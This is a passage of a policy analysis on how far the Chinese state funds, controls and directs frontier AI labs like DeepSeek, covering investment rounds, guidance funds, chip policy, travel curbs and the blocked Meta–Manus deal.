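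Scanlon is most convincing on talent. Zhejiang University was the second-largest beneficiary of a national research programme that had given out $3 billion, with a particular focus on AI. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek succeeded with "limited — if any — direct state support", but they agree with her about talent. They describe the engineers produced by China's education policy and research funding as the "bedrock" of the country's open-weight models. DeepSeek's habit of hiring from Chinese universities is often cited to show its independence from foreign training, and it also shows how much the company owed to public universities.

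Local support began long before DeepSeek existed. An article summarized in the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* credits decades of provincial, city and district policy for the rise of six Hangzhou technology companies, including DeepSeek. Carnegie Endowment researchers note that regulation and censorship also kept most Western competitors out of China, which let the older internet companies grow quickly at home. Alibaba's earnings there helped pay for its Qwen models.

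This is strong evidence against the claim that the state matters little. It is much weaker evidence that the state directs the labs, because many companies shared the same universities, city and protected market, and few of them produced anything like R1. The private-initiative account is compatible with a state that trains engineers who later decide for themselves what to build. Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, for instance, describes DeepSeek as a product of the private sector and local open-source communities, but the state had educated many of the people in those communities.

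One of Scanlon's arguments concerns whether the state or DeepSeek moved first. She writes that Premier Li Qiang invited Liang Wenfeng to offer opinions in early 2024, and takes this as proof that China already saw DeepSeek as a champion. Meinhardt and colleagues write that the invitation came only after DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, had attracted wide attention. If they are right, Scanlon's date is about a year too early, and the premier was recognizing success DeepSeek had already achieved.

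### "Private in name only"

A more radical objection is that no large Chinese company is private in the usual sense, because the party can reach any of them through regulators, courts and banks, whoever owns its shares. In *The CCP Absorbs China’s Private Sector*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Johnson describes the crackdown of 2020 and 2021 as the prelude to a larger effort by Xi Jinping, starting in mid-2021, to restore the party's political authority across the whole economy.

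The methods include party branches inside companies and "golden shares", small stakes that come with special rights. *Can Chinese Firms Be Truly Private*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, lists both and raises the question of how much control they give the party, since the list alone doesn't show this.

Cheng and Lim, who teach and research law in Singapore and Hong Kong, looked at the "AI national champions", 15 companies to which the science ministry assigned leading roles between 2017 and 2019. On average, state bodies owned 6.17 percent of them. That average overstates the typical stake because one company, the camera maker Hikvision, was 41.6 percent state-owned. Ten of the 15 had no state equity. The paper is careless in places. For example, its text counts three companies with state shareholders, but its table lists five.

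Cheng and Lim still see limits on the companies' freedom. They describe how China Mobile, which owns about 12 percent of the speech company iFlytek, nominates a director to a committee that advises on strategy and research priorities. The internet regulator controls a fund that holds small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. A golden share is often only 1 percent, but it can carry a veto over investments and senior appointments. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have also held seats in national political bodies. Cheng and Lim argue that companies adjust to the party's wishes through "internalized awareness of political expectations" and without formal orders.

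That is plausible, and an outsider who looked only at shareholdings would miss it. But Cheng and Lim give no case in which a state-appointed director or a golden share changed what a company researched, and they say they did not try to measure outcomes. Only one of their 15 companies, Alibaba's cloud business, is among the frontier labs. Political ties are also too common to distinguish one company from another. An earlier study they cite found only five of China's 100 largest private companies whose founders or controllers had no formal ties to the party-state.

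The objection is most useful as a warning against reading too much into the word "private". Ownership doesn't protect a Chinese company from the party the way it would protect an American one from the White House, so Liang's majority stake doesn't prove independence. But the objection doesn't explain why the labs behave so differently, because the party has the same authority over labs that publish their weights and labs that keep them secret, and over companies that pursue AGI and companies that sell virtual shop assistants. The simplest explanation is that their managers made different choices.

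### Strong but handicapped

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, accept nearly all the claims about the party's power in the state-directed account, but reach the opposite conclusion about the danger. They write that the party controls courts, markets and banks and "even commands private firms". They argue that such a regime can mobilize huge resources and produce "shining stars" such as DeepSeek, as the Soviet Union produced Sputnik.

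Guo and Xu argue that China cannot produce the long series of connected innovations that an industrial revolution requires. Companies need customers who can afford new technology, but in their account the Chinese state holds down household income by keeping key resources for itself. Capital goes to projects that officials favour. Wages are lower than in the United States, so companies have less reason to automate, and falling prices and excess capacity make matters worse. Guo and Xu add that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent. They attribute the gap to export controls and a lack of funding.

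The comparison with Sputnik is the weakest part. The Soviet state ordered and built its satellite, while a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, and Guo and Xu offer no evidence that the party commanded its work. R1 wasn't an isolated success either. Five Chinese companies had models near the top of the open-weight rankings a month before the essay appeared. But Guo and Xu's economic argument doesn't depend on the comparison, because China could have excellent labs and still lack the customers to make them profitable. Ding raised a similar concern on different grounds in *China's AI Implementation Gap*. He found China weak at spreading new technology through its economy, citing the limited adoption of earlier digital tools, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills.

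Knowing how far the party-state directs the labs would not establish how formidable they are. Congressional reports tend to assume that state direction makes the industry more dangerous, while Guo and Xu think party control will hold Chinese AI back. Zeng also thinks Americans exaggerate the threat, but on the grounds that Beijing controls so little. Triolo and Scott attributed the industry's strength to its independence.

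## Who pays for China's frontier models

Private money paid for China's best-known models. DeepSeek had no known state shareholder until June 2026, after it had released V3, R1 and V4. State-owned investors have since put close to 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) into the company. Alibaba and ByteDance pay for their models mainly out of profits, while Zhipu has raised some of its capital from city governments.

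### Profits, venture capital and the stock market

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund could support DeepSeek alone because the company was cheap to run. *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* (张, 2026) reports, citing The Information, a US technology publication, that DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2025, and about 11 billion in the first seven months of 2026, on renting servers and buying chips.

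Sales covered little of this spending. In those seven months DeepSeek had revenue of about 475 million yuan and a net loss of about 715 million, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven-month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan, report says*. The loss is far smaller than the infrastructure bill, probably because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years. But the company still needed the cash, and High-Flyer, which had put in about $420 million by early 2025, was unlikely to provide $1.6 billion every seven months.

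In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year, and that September it said it would spend more. ByteDance was planning capital spending of about 160 billion yuan for 2026, the Financial Times reported in December 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta began 2026 with plans to spend roughly $650 billion between them that year, and later raised the total above $700 billion. On average, each of the four planned to spend about ten times the yearly amount in Alibaba's original pledge. The comparison is rough, because Alibaba and the American companies also build data centres for outside customers, and construction costs less in China. Still, the gap makes it hard to argue that public money has bought Chinese labs an advantage in computing power.

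The start-ups had to raise money in a poor market. *Spread Thin* (2023), a study of Chinese research funding from the New York consultancy Rhodium Group, found that venture capital investment in China fell by 48 percent in 2022 and by another 17 percent in the first half of 2023. Foreign investors took part in 21 percent of deals in 2021 and 10 percent in 2023. Big internet companies made up part of the shortfall. Alibaba invested about $800 million in Moonshot in the year to March 2024, for roughly 36 percent of the company.

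Zhipu and MiniMax each raised roughly $600 million by listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Zhipu had lost nearly 3 billion yuan (more than $400 million) in 2024, so its listing raised enough to cover well over a year of losses at that rate.

### State investors at DeepSeek

Liang originally wanted to raise only a small amount. The Decoder's *Deepseek nears $45 billion valuation as China's state chip fund leads round* reports that he meant to set a valuation for employees' stock options and stop competitors from poaching his staff. The talks then grew into a much larger round, and the state chip fund, known as the Big Fund, at first seemed likely to lead it.

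Mint reported in June 2026 that a different state investor, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, had at one point planned to lead the round. The two reports may refer to the same money, since the Big Fund's third phase supplied nearly all of the AI fund's capital. The AI fund eventually bought about 0.3 percent of the company.

The second round closed that October and was twice as big as the first. The Chinese financial outlet Caiwen, again relaying The Information, published amounts for the main investors in both rounds. The table combines these amounts with The Decoder's figure for Liang.

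| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 | none reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker, and its chairman | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith, a venture capital firm | 3 | 7.5 |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
| All state investors together | about 1 | about 28 |
| Whole round | more than 50 | 105.5 |

China Mobile, China Telecom, two brokerages and the insurer China Life each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan. State investors supplied about 19 percent of the money over the two rounds, and technology companies about 42 percent.

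The state's share of DeepSeek is much smaller than its share of the company's second funding round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found in registration records that the second-round investors hold 17.3 percent of DeepSeek through a single partnership. If state investors put up 27 percent of that round, their indirect stake in DeepSeek is a little under 5 percent. China Mobile's is about 1.3 percent.

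These figures may understate the state's presence because Caiwen lists the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT as industrial investors, although state funds are large shareholders in both. Analysts who count every company with a large state shareholder as part of the state would get a higher total.

DeepSeek could probably have done without the state's money. At the rate it spent in early 2026, the state's contribution would pay for about a year and a half of infrastructure, and the rest of the money for more than six years. Investors were also competing to get in. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through the second round, which Caiwen attributes to both the rising price of Nvidia's best chips and fears of an AI bubble. But the company's costs are growing fast, and according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, over four times as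 much as DeepSeek's two rounds together. If DeepSeek tries to close that gap, it may need the state investors more than it does now.

### From announcement to disbursement

Many claims of massive state funding for Chinese AI are based on guidance funds, which are government-backed investment funds meant to draw private money into favoured industries. Scanlon, the analyst who argued in Lawfare that the state had backed DeepSeek's rise, wrote that China had set up more than 2,100 of them by 2022, with a combined target of $1.86 trillion, though she added that many fall short of their targets. Rhodium Group estimates that guidance funds put 83 billion yuan, about $12.3 billion, into high-tech companies in 2022. The $1.86 trillion target covers many years and all industries, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but readers who see only the target will badly overestimate what companies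 receive.

The gap arises because an agency announces a fund with a target size that includes money it hopes others will contribute. It then contributes its own share, from taxes or land sales, and looks for partners. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, explain that these partners, officially called "social capital", are often state-owned companies or state banks. The agency usually runs the fund and keeps a veto over its investments.

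Beraja and colleagues found that guidance funds send 73 percent of their money through intermediary funds, some of which invest in further funds. They had to trace up to four layers of investment to link 90 percent of the money to companies that make or sell something. Adding up the announced size of every fund therefore counts some of the same money several times. A company at the end of the chain may wait years for its share, which comes as an investment that the fund hopes to sell at a profit.

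China's planning commission announced the largest recent example in March 2025, a national venture capital fund of about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion). The commission hoped the fund would reach that total over its twenty-year life, including money from local governments and private investors. That averages about 50 billion yuan a year across all the country's advanced industries, less than half of what DeepSeek alone raised in October 2026. When the fund started work in December 2025, its three regional funds had a little over 50 billion yuan each.

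The fund would be of little use to a frontier lab. Officials said it would mainly back start-ups valued at less than 500 million yuan and invest no more than 50 million yuan in each. DeepSeek is valued at 615.5 billion yuan, more than a thousand times the 500 million threshold. The fund may instead help a younger company that succeeds DeepSeek in ten years.

The national AI fund is a better fit for the labs. It dates from January 2025 and has capital of about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). It has put 2 billion yuan, about 3 percent of that, into DeepSeek over the two rounds. The fund's entire capital is less than 40 percent of what DeepSeek raised in 2026.

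### Does private money follow the state?

Beraja and colleagues compared government and private investment using records of 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies through mid-2023. AI companies received 23 percent of the government funds' money ($184 billion since 2000), only slightly more than their 21 percent share of private venture investment.

The study defines an AI company very broadly. The economists searched the business descriptions in 80 million company registrations for keywords that included "Big Data", "Robotics" and "Automation" as well as "Deep Learning", and counted 1.4 million AI firms. A maker of warehouse conveyor belts or a marketing agency that analyses customer data could qualify. Government funds invested in 9,623 of these firms, at an average of about $19 million each.

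Beraja and colleagues' figure of $184 billion is hard to reconcile with Rhodium Group's estimate that guidance funds invested less than 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) in all high-tech companies from 2018 to 2022. Beraja and colleagues cover a longer period, but the government funds' AI investments only began to grow steadily in 2015. Rhodium's assumption that 35 percent of guidance fund money goes to high-tech companies and the breadth of Beraja and colleagues' keywords may each explain part of the difference. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of state spending on frontier labs or similar companies.

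The study's best-known finding is that among AI firms that received both government and private investment, the government invested first in about 71 percent of cases. Private investors were also more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company itself than when the money came through another fund. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors treat the state's choice as a sign that the company is good or that officials will favor it. Some of this has a simpler explanation, which is that many government funds exist to back young local companies and would be expected to invest early even if private investors ignored their choices.

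The economists also compared the companies' software output. At the time of investment, privately backed firms had produced three times as much as government-backed firms. Output at the government-backed firms later grew faster, by around 500 percent by the end of 2023, but was still lower in total. This growth is evidence against the idea that officials simply waste the money or give it to friends. It "remains unclear" whether the returns justify such large sums, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the study.

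DeepSeek's funding reversed the usual order. Its founder's fund invested first. Three years later, private investors bought in and the state took a small stake at the same time, and large state-owned companies invested after that. The study ends in mid-2023, when DeepSeek and Moonshot were only months old, so it describes the AI industry before the frontier labs. Zhipu fits the study's pattern more closely, because its city investors put in money ten months before it listed.

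### The 60 percent estimate

Rhodium Group is also the source of the much-quoted estimate that about 60 percent of the money for Chinese science and technology in 2020 came from government-related sources. The estimate covers every field of science, including spending on universities, public research institutes and construction, and has no separate figure for AI. People sometimes cite it incorrectly as the state-funded share of Chinese AI research.

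Official statistics show companies paying for most of China's research and development. Yicai Global's *Companies Account for Over 70% of China's R&D Investment, Report Says* cites a Chinese university study that puts their share at 77 percent in 2020 and the government's at less than 20 percent. Rhodium argues that the official government share badly underestimates indirect support. Its own estimate adds tax breaks, guidance funds and "new infrastructure", such as data centres that local governments finance with bonds. Rhodium extrapolated the infrastructure figure from eight provinces.

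Tax breaks account for the biggest difference between the official figures and Rhodium's. When a company spends its own money on research and then pays less tax, official statisticians count the spending as corporate, while Rhodium counts the tax saving as government support. Both methods are reasonable, but Rhodium defines tax incentives broadly, including various kinds of relief for start-ups and small businesses. By its count, they came to about 1 trillion yuan in 2021, only a third of which came from the main deduction for research spending.

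Direct research subsidies to companies are much smaller. Rhodium cites a 2019 estimate of $9.4 billion from CSIS's *Red Ink*, which put all Chinese industrial policy spending that year at $248 billion or more. A tax break also gives officials little say over research, because a company generally qualifies by meeting published conditions and then chooses its own projects. If most state support for corporate research takes this form, the 60 percent figure is good evidence that Beijing lowers the cost of research, but not that it decides what companies study.

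According to the estimate, universities and public research institutes carry out 85 percent of China's basic research and got about 70 percent of their science budget from the government in 2022. This funding is the strongest financial link between the state and DeepSeek's early models, because the company hired its researchers from Chinese universities.

### City subsidies and compute vouchers

Local governments account for about two-thirds of China's government spending on science and technology. The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, describes how industrial parks in Hangzhou attract AI companies with cheap land, rent subsidies, tax incentives and help with recruitment. Its article credits this local support with incubating DeepSeek, but names no grant or subsidy that the company received.

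The newest kind of help is the compute voucher, which pays part of a start-up's cloud computing bill. Scanlon counted at least 17 provinces that had promised vouchers, worth up to roughly $300,000 per company. That much would help a young company with twenty employees, but DeepSeek spent about the same amount on infrastructure every hour in the first seven months of 2026.

Even citywide subsidies are small compared with DeepSeek's infrastructure costs. Hangzhou planned to give all its companies a total of 250 million yuan a year in vouchers, which would have covered about five days of DeepSeek's infrastructure costs in 2026. Shanghai, where MiniMax has its headquarters, announced a package of 1 billion yuan in July 2025 for computing, the use of models and training data, which would have covered less than three weeks. DeepSeek's costs were far lower in 2025, when a year of Hangzhou's vouchers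 would have covered two and a half months, so such schemes can matter to a lab at an early stage. But Liang told an interviewer in July 2024 that money "has never been the problem" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips.

Cities may also have less money to give in future. Rhodium Group found that local governments' income from land sales, which helps pay for guidance funds and infrastructure, fell by 23 percent between 2021 and 2022. It expected the state to concentrate its scarcer money on fewer companies that matter to national security. DeepSeek's second round seems to fit this partly, though the money came mostly from state-owned companies with their own profits.

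### What investors got for their money

The known terms of DeepSeek's funding deals favour Liang, which suggests that state funding did not buy control of the company's research. The first-round investors other than the AI fund gave up their votes and promised to hold their stakes for five years unless the company listed sooner. Liang told them that he would keep pursuing AGI and releasing open models, and that he put basic research ahead of short-term profit. The clearest known case of investors pushing DeepSeek towards a product is about revenue. Some investors have since pressed the company to find more ways to charge its users, Mint reports, and it is enlarging its teams for AI agents.

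The AI fund kept its votes, but its 0.3 percent stake is too small to outvote other shareholders. It could still have negotiated a veto or a right to information, as holders of golden shares do, but nobody has reported either.

Liang probably wouldn't ignore a request from a state-owned shareholder, however many votes it holds, but he was also unlikely to ignore a request from the state before it owned any shares. DeepSeek spent the year before its first funding round helping Huawei and other Chinese chip companies run large models on their products, as Beijing wanted, so state investment wasn't what persuaded it to help.

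State money gives officials more leverage over a company that can't easily replace it. Among the six labs, Zhipu is the most likely to be in that position. In March 2025, when it was losing money quickly and had just lost access to American suppliers, city investors provided more than a billion yuan, equal to about four months of its losses at the previous year's rate. Such investors usually want local growth. Many government funds must invest in their own area, so a lab that takes their money may have to open an office or register a subsidiary there, which affects where it works more than what it studies.

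A government can influence research more directly as a customer. Beraja and colleagues put Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. Three of them had earlier found that police and other agencies helped drive innovation in facial recognition by buying the technology. SenseTime and its rivals developed what those agencies wanted to buy. DeepSeek gets its revenue partly from developers around the world who pay to use its models, and the government has much less influence over what those developers want.

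## What Beijing has ordered, approved and blocked since DeepSeek

State investors hold only a small stake in DeepSeek, but Chinese officials can influence a lab without owning shares. They can stop it from taking American investment, buying chips, selling itself to a foreign buyer or sending its engineers abroad. They have used these powers often since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. There is much less evidence that they have told labs what to research.

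The table lists Beijing's main actions from then until autumn 2026. "Unnamed" marks accounts based on anonymous sources or on reports that cite no published order.

| Date | Act | Kind | Response and cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Xi Jinping meets entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma | Neither; a sign of favour | No known cost | Public |
| Early 2025 | Zhejiang authorities screen DeepSeek's investors and warn off headhunters; some staff hand in passports | Permission | Staff complied; less freedom to travel or change jobs | Unnamed |
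| 2025 | Authorities tell AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the US | Permission, as advice | Unclear | Unnamed |
| March 2025 | Regulators require labels on AI-generated content from September | Instruction, on outputs | Services must add visible labels and metadata | Public |
| 2025, after R1 | Authorities press DeepSeek to train on domestic chips | Instruction | DeepSeek tried; technical trouble, perhaps delay | Unnamed |
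| Early 2026 | Beijing approves purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance | Permission, granted | Access to better chips | Unnamed |
| January to April 2026 | Regulators review Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus and order its reversal | Permission, refused | Both companies complied by August; Meta lost a $2 billion acquisition | Public order; unnamed on a travel ban |
| April 2026 | Planning commission requires clearance for American capital in Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance | Permission | Fewer possible investors | Unnamed |
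| By May 2026 | Leading AI staff at private companies need approval to travel abroad | Permission | Recruitment may suffer | Unnamed |
| June 2026 | New rules tighten control of overseas deals | Permission | Harder to sell or move a company | Public |
| June and July 2026 | Commerce ministry discusses limits on foreign access to advanced models | None yet | Labs attended the talks | Unnamed |
| September 2026 | Rules on exit bans take effect; some executives' families need approval to travel | Permission | Families lose freedom to travel | Public rules; unnamed on families |
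| September 2026 | Internet regulator investigates DeepSeek and Moonshot over data sent to an American model | Enforcement of data law | Officials interviewed executives | Unnamed |

Eight of the thirteen entries concern permission. Only two are instructions, and one of those is about labels.

That count probably understates how often officials give instructions. Most of these acts became public because someone told a foreign reporter, and people are more likely to complain about losing a passport than about a request they were happy to follow. A phone call to a founder leaves no document. Outsiders would be more likely to notice an order that changed a lab's research, since the lab would eventually release different models, but they could still mistake the change for a business decision.

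### Registering a public model

A lab that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must register it under the 2023 rules on generative AI. The filing goes to the internet regulator, normally through a provincial office, and contains the lab's own security assessment, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The regulator relies on a technical standard from TC260, an associated standards body. Carnegie Endowment researchers call the requirements "highly burdensome" but say they gave developers a clearer way to comply. The February 2024 version lists 31 risks, including discrimination, trade secret theft and inciting subversion. Company staff must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test set, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of them acceptably. Staff must also check at least 4,000 samples of the training data by hand,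 and at least 96 percent of those must be acceptable.

A separate test requires the model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses every question that mentions politics. The regulator's teams then do their own audits, which the Carnegie researchers say concentrate on politically sensitive questions.

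Qian analysed the filings and found that they usually lag development by two to five months, though companies spend part of that time on their own preparation.

These tests restrict the output of public services far more than they restrict research. None of them limits a model's size, the computing power used to train it or its coding ability. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. The check on training data is the main way the tests affect research, though indirectly, because a lab that plans to register a model has to filter its data before training.

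The regulator seems to have become more relaxed even about content as it gained experience. The Carnegie researchers suggest that officials may see less danger in chatbots than in social media. A chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one person, while a social media post about it can reach millions.

### Pressure to use Chinese chips

DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia hardware. In the best-known case of state instruction, Chinese authorities then pushed the company to use domestic chips for R1's planned successor, R2, according to industry reports cited by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. DeepSeek tried Huawei's Ascend chips and reportedly ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limitations in Huawei's software.

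DeepSeek's next major model, V4, did not come out until April 2026, fifteen months after R1. It is hard to say how much of that delay came from official pressure. In mid-2025 the Carnegie researchers thought R2 might be late because DeepSeek couldn't get enough high-end chips, which would make American export controls the cause. Both explanations could be right, since a lab short of Nvidia chips has its own reasons to try Huawei's. Shortly before V4's release, the commission's staff wrote that DeepSeek had "purportedly" relied on Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker. If so, it kept working with domestic suppliers despite the trouble.

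Beijing has been more flexible with the biggest companies. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200, a previous-generation chip, case by case. China's government then approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. The report cited press estimates that more than 400,000 chips could reach China's leading AI companies. Chinese officials would have refused the purchases if they had wanted only to build up Huawei.

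The committee reads this as a Chinese plan to steer less demanding work towards domestic chips while using H200s to keep the country's best models competitive. It quotes Wei Shaojun saying that the purpose of importing is "to catch up better". It presents this as Beijing being open about its aims, but Wei is a vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, and his remark isn't a government order. The companies could equally have chosen to divide the work this way themselves, since they have good commercial reasons to save their best chips for training.

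The labs have also gone abroad for computing power. The committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in data centres in Southeast Asia, where it could use Nvidia chips, and that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s in Malaysia through another company. The committee considers this a loophole in American export controls. It also complicates the view that the labs carry out state goals. Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China needed an AI hardware and software system under its own control, but a year later two of the six frontier labs were reportedly doing or preparing some of their most important work on American chips abroad.

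### Why the state directs chipmaking more closely

The evidence of state direction is much stronger in chipmaking. Chan (2026), the Brookings scholar who testified alongside Mahmood, told the Select Committee that China is pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make itself largely self-sufficient in semiconductors. The effort is far older than the AI labs. China's two largest foundries, which make chips designed by other companies, date from the 1990s and 2000, and the government set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the industry by 2030.

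Chan attributes the recent acceleration largely to American controls. The state now supports Chinese makers of etching, deposition and lithography machines, and the current five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" in the sector. Domestic companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of that market.

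The Manhattan Project comparison fits the ambition better than the organization. The US Army ran the original project, whereas Chan writes that Huawei, which describes itself as employee-owned, has taken the lead in coordinating foundries and equipment makers. He doesn't say which officials, if any, supervise that work. Coordination also appears weak. The Select Committee counts about a dozen Chinese chipmakers with incompatible software, which makes it harder for a lab to switch between them. A planner in full control would probably have imposed a common standard by now.

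The results are mixed too. According to the committee, China's leading foundry still could not make the most advanced processors in volume, and its main memory company had not begun mass production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Officials direct the chip industry more closely than AI labs partly because they know what they want from it. They can aim to make a machine or component that a Dutch or Taiwanese company already sells, whereas the planners of 2017 had no existing reasoning model to copy. A chip programme also needs dozens of suppliers to make equipment that works together, and it may take a decade to pay off. Few private investors will wait that long, while a single hedge fund could pay for DeepSeek's early models.

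The conflict between each lab's interests and China's over chips matters at least as much. Each lab is better off with Nvidia's chips, which are faster and run the software its engineers already know. China as a whole gains a domestic supplier only if its labs use worse chips for some years, and no lab has much reason to volunteer, so the government has to push them. With models, officials and labs have mostly shared the goal of better Chinese models that many people use.

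This makes the lack of known orders about models harder to interpret. Officials may have left the labs alone out of restraint, or because they had nothing to ask for. The two sides' interests clearly diverged only over chips, and there the authorities did intervene. But they did so only partially, since the government approved the H200 purchases and the companies continued to rent Nvidia chips abroad.

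### Keeping people and companies in China

Most of the other acts, starting with those involving DeepSeek, aim to stop something valuable from leaving the country. Within months of R1's release, authorities in DeepSeek's home province of Zhejiang were reportedly screening investors before they could meet the company's managers, and had told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees gave up their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets.

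Travel controls then spread to other companies. Some engineers had long been required to report foreign trips, but in May 2026 Bloomberg reported that selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before leaving. According to the story, which The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials choose individuals by their importance to the country as well as by their job or employer. China has long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned enterprises, but extending them to private companies was new.

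By September, the authorities had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. The State Council's new exit rules took effect the same month. *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that the rules let officials stop a citizen from leaving for breaking export or technology transfer rules if the breach could endanger China's industrial or technological security.

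The most dramatic intervention was against Manus, an AI agent company rather than a frontier lab. Its agent is a program that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect founded Manus, which had annual recurring revenue of $100 million eight months after launching its product, according to *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026).

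After the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it in 2025, Manus tried to stop being a Chinese company. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that it closed its offices in China, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, which allowed its parent to avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI. Meta bought Manus at the end of December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

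Chinese regulators began to review Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026, and in March they stopped two co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April the planning commission prohibited the foreign investment and ordered the parties to undo the completed purchase. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* explains that the commission claimed authority over a Singapore company because Chinese teams had developed its technology in China. Accounts differ on how much of Manus was still in China. IBTimes UK cites a New York Times report that its developers were in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale, whereas The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that the core team moved to Singapore.

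A person briefed on the commission's thinking told the Financial Times that completed deals are hard to unwind, and that the order was mainly a warning and a bargaining chip before Xi's summit with President Trump. That underestimated the order, since Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by mid-June (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August Manus said it would become independent again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). It also had to delete data that its users had created since 29 December. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, called the outcome a "rare unwinding".

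The Manus case is the best evidence of how far Beijing's power to block deals extends. It affected a company registered abroad, an American buyer and a deal that had already closed, and two of the founders were within the regulators' reach while the decision was being made. But no account of the case describes officials asking Manus to change its product. The company promised new features for the same kind of agent in its August statement.

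The order also affected companies with no ties to Meta. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". The planning commission's limits on American capital in Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance came out the same month, and regulators were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese companies that list in Hong Kong through offshore entities. Together with the June rules on overseas deals, these measures leave labs more dependent on Chinese investors, including the state funds and state-owned companies that bought into DeepSeek that year.

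### Foreign access to Chinese models

For most of this period Beijing placed no comparable restrictions on models, although anyone abroad could download the best ones. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, argues in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that the government already had the legal power to restrict open-weight releases, so the absence of limits suggests officials weren't worried enough to use it.

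In the spring of 2026, Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time, and some observers wondered whether officials had told it to. Then DeepSeek released V4 openly in April, and Moonshot and Zhipu also published new weights. Webster concluded that Alibaba had probably made a business decision. This is reasonable, because such an order would probably have gone to Alibaba's competitors too.

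Officials' attitude to foreign access may be changing. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to Chinese models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the Reuters report as carried by The Straits Times, says the talks covered closed and open models, including unreleased ones, and that officials also raised limits on who may fund AI start-ups. Reuters' sources did not know whether or when any restriction would take effect. In November the chairmen of two House committees still described such restrictions as something Beijing had considered.

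Chinese legal experts discussed one possible design in May, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file basic open-source tools. More advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would be barred from public release or limited to use inside China. This would be a significant change from the existing registration, which tests whether a model's answers are politically acceptable rather than whether the model is too capable to share. Labs that depend on foreign developers using their models would have a reason to consider the regulator's view before deciding what to build.

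American labs already face similar limits. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. Washington later lifted the limits on one of them. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* that China will have to accept that some models "will eventually become dangerous". Beijing, like Washington, can have strong views about who may use a model without having decided how the lab should build it.

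### Tighter control and the labs' response

The Carnegie researchers made no firm forecast, but they thought R1 might bring tighter control because Chinese leaders have tended to restrict technology companies when they feel confident. They cited the early measures against DeepSeek as a possible sign of this change. Those measures fit the older pattern well because they came soon after DeepSeek's success and applied specifically to that company.

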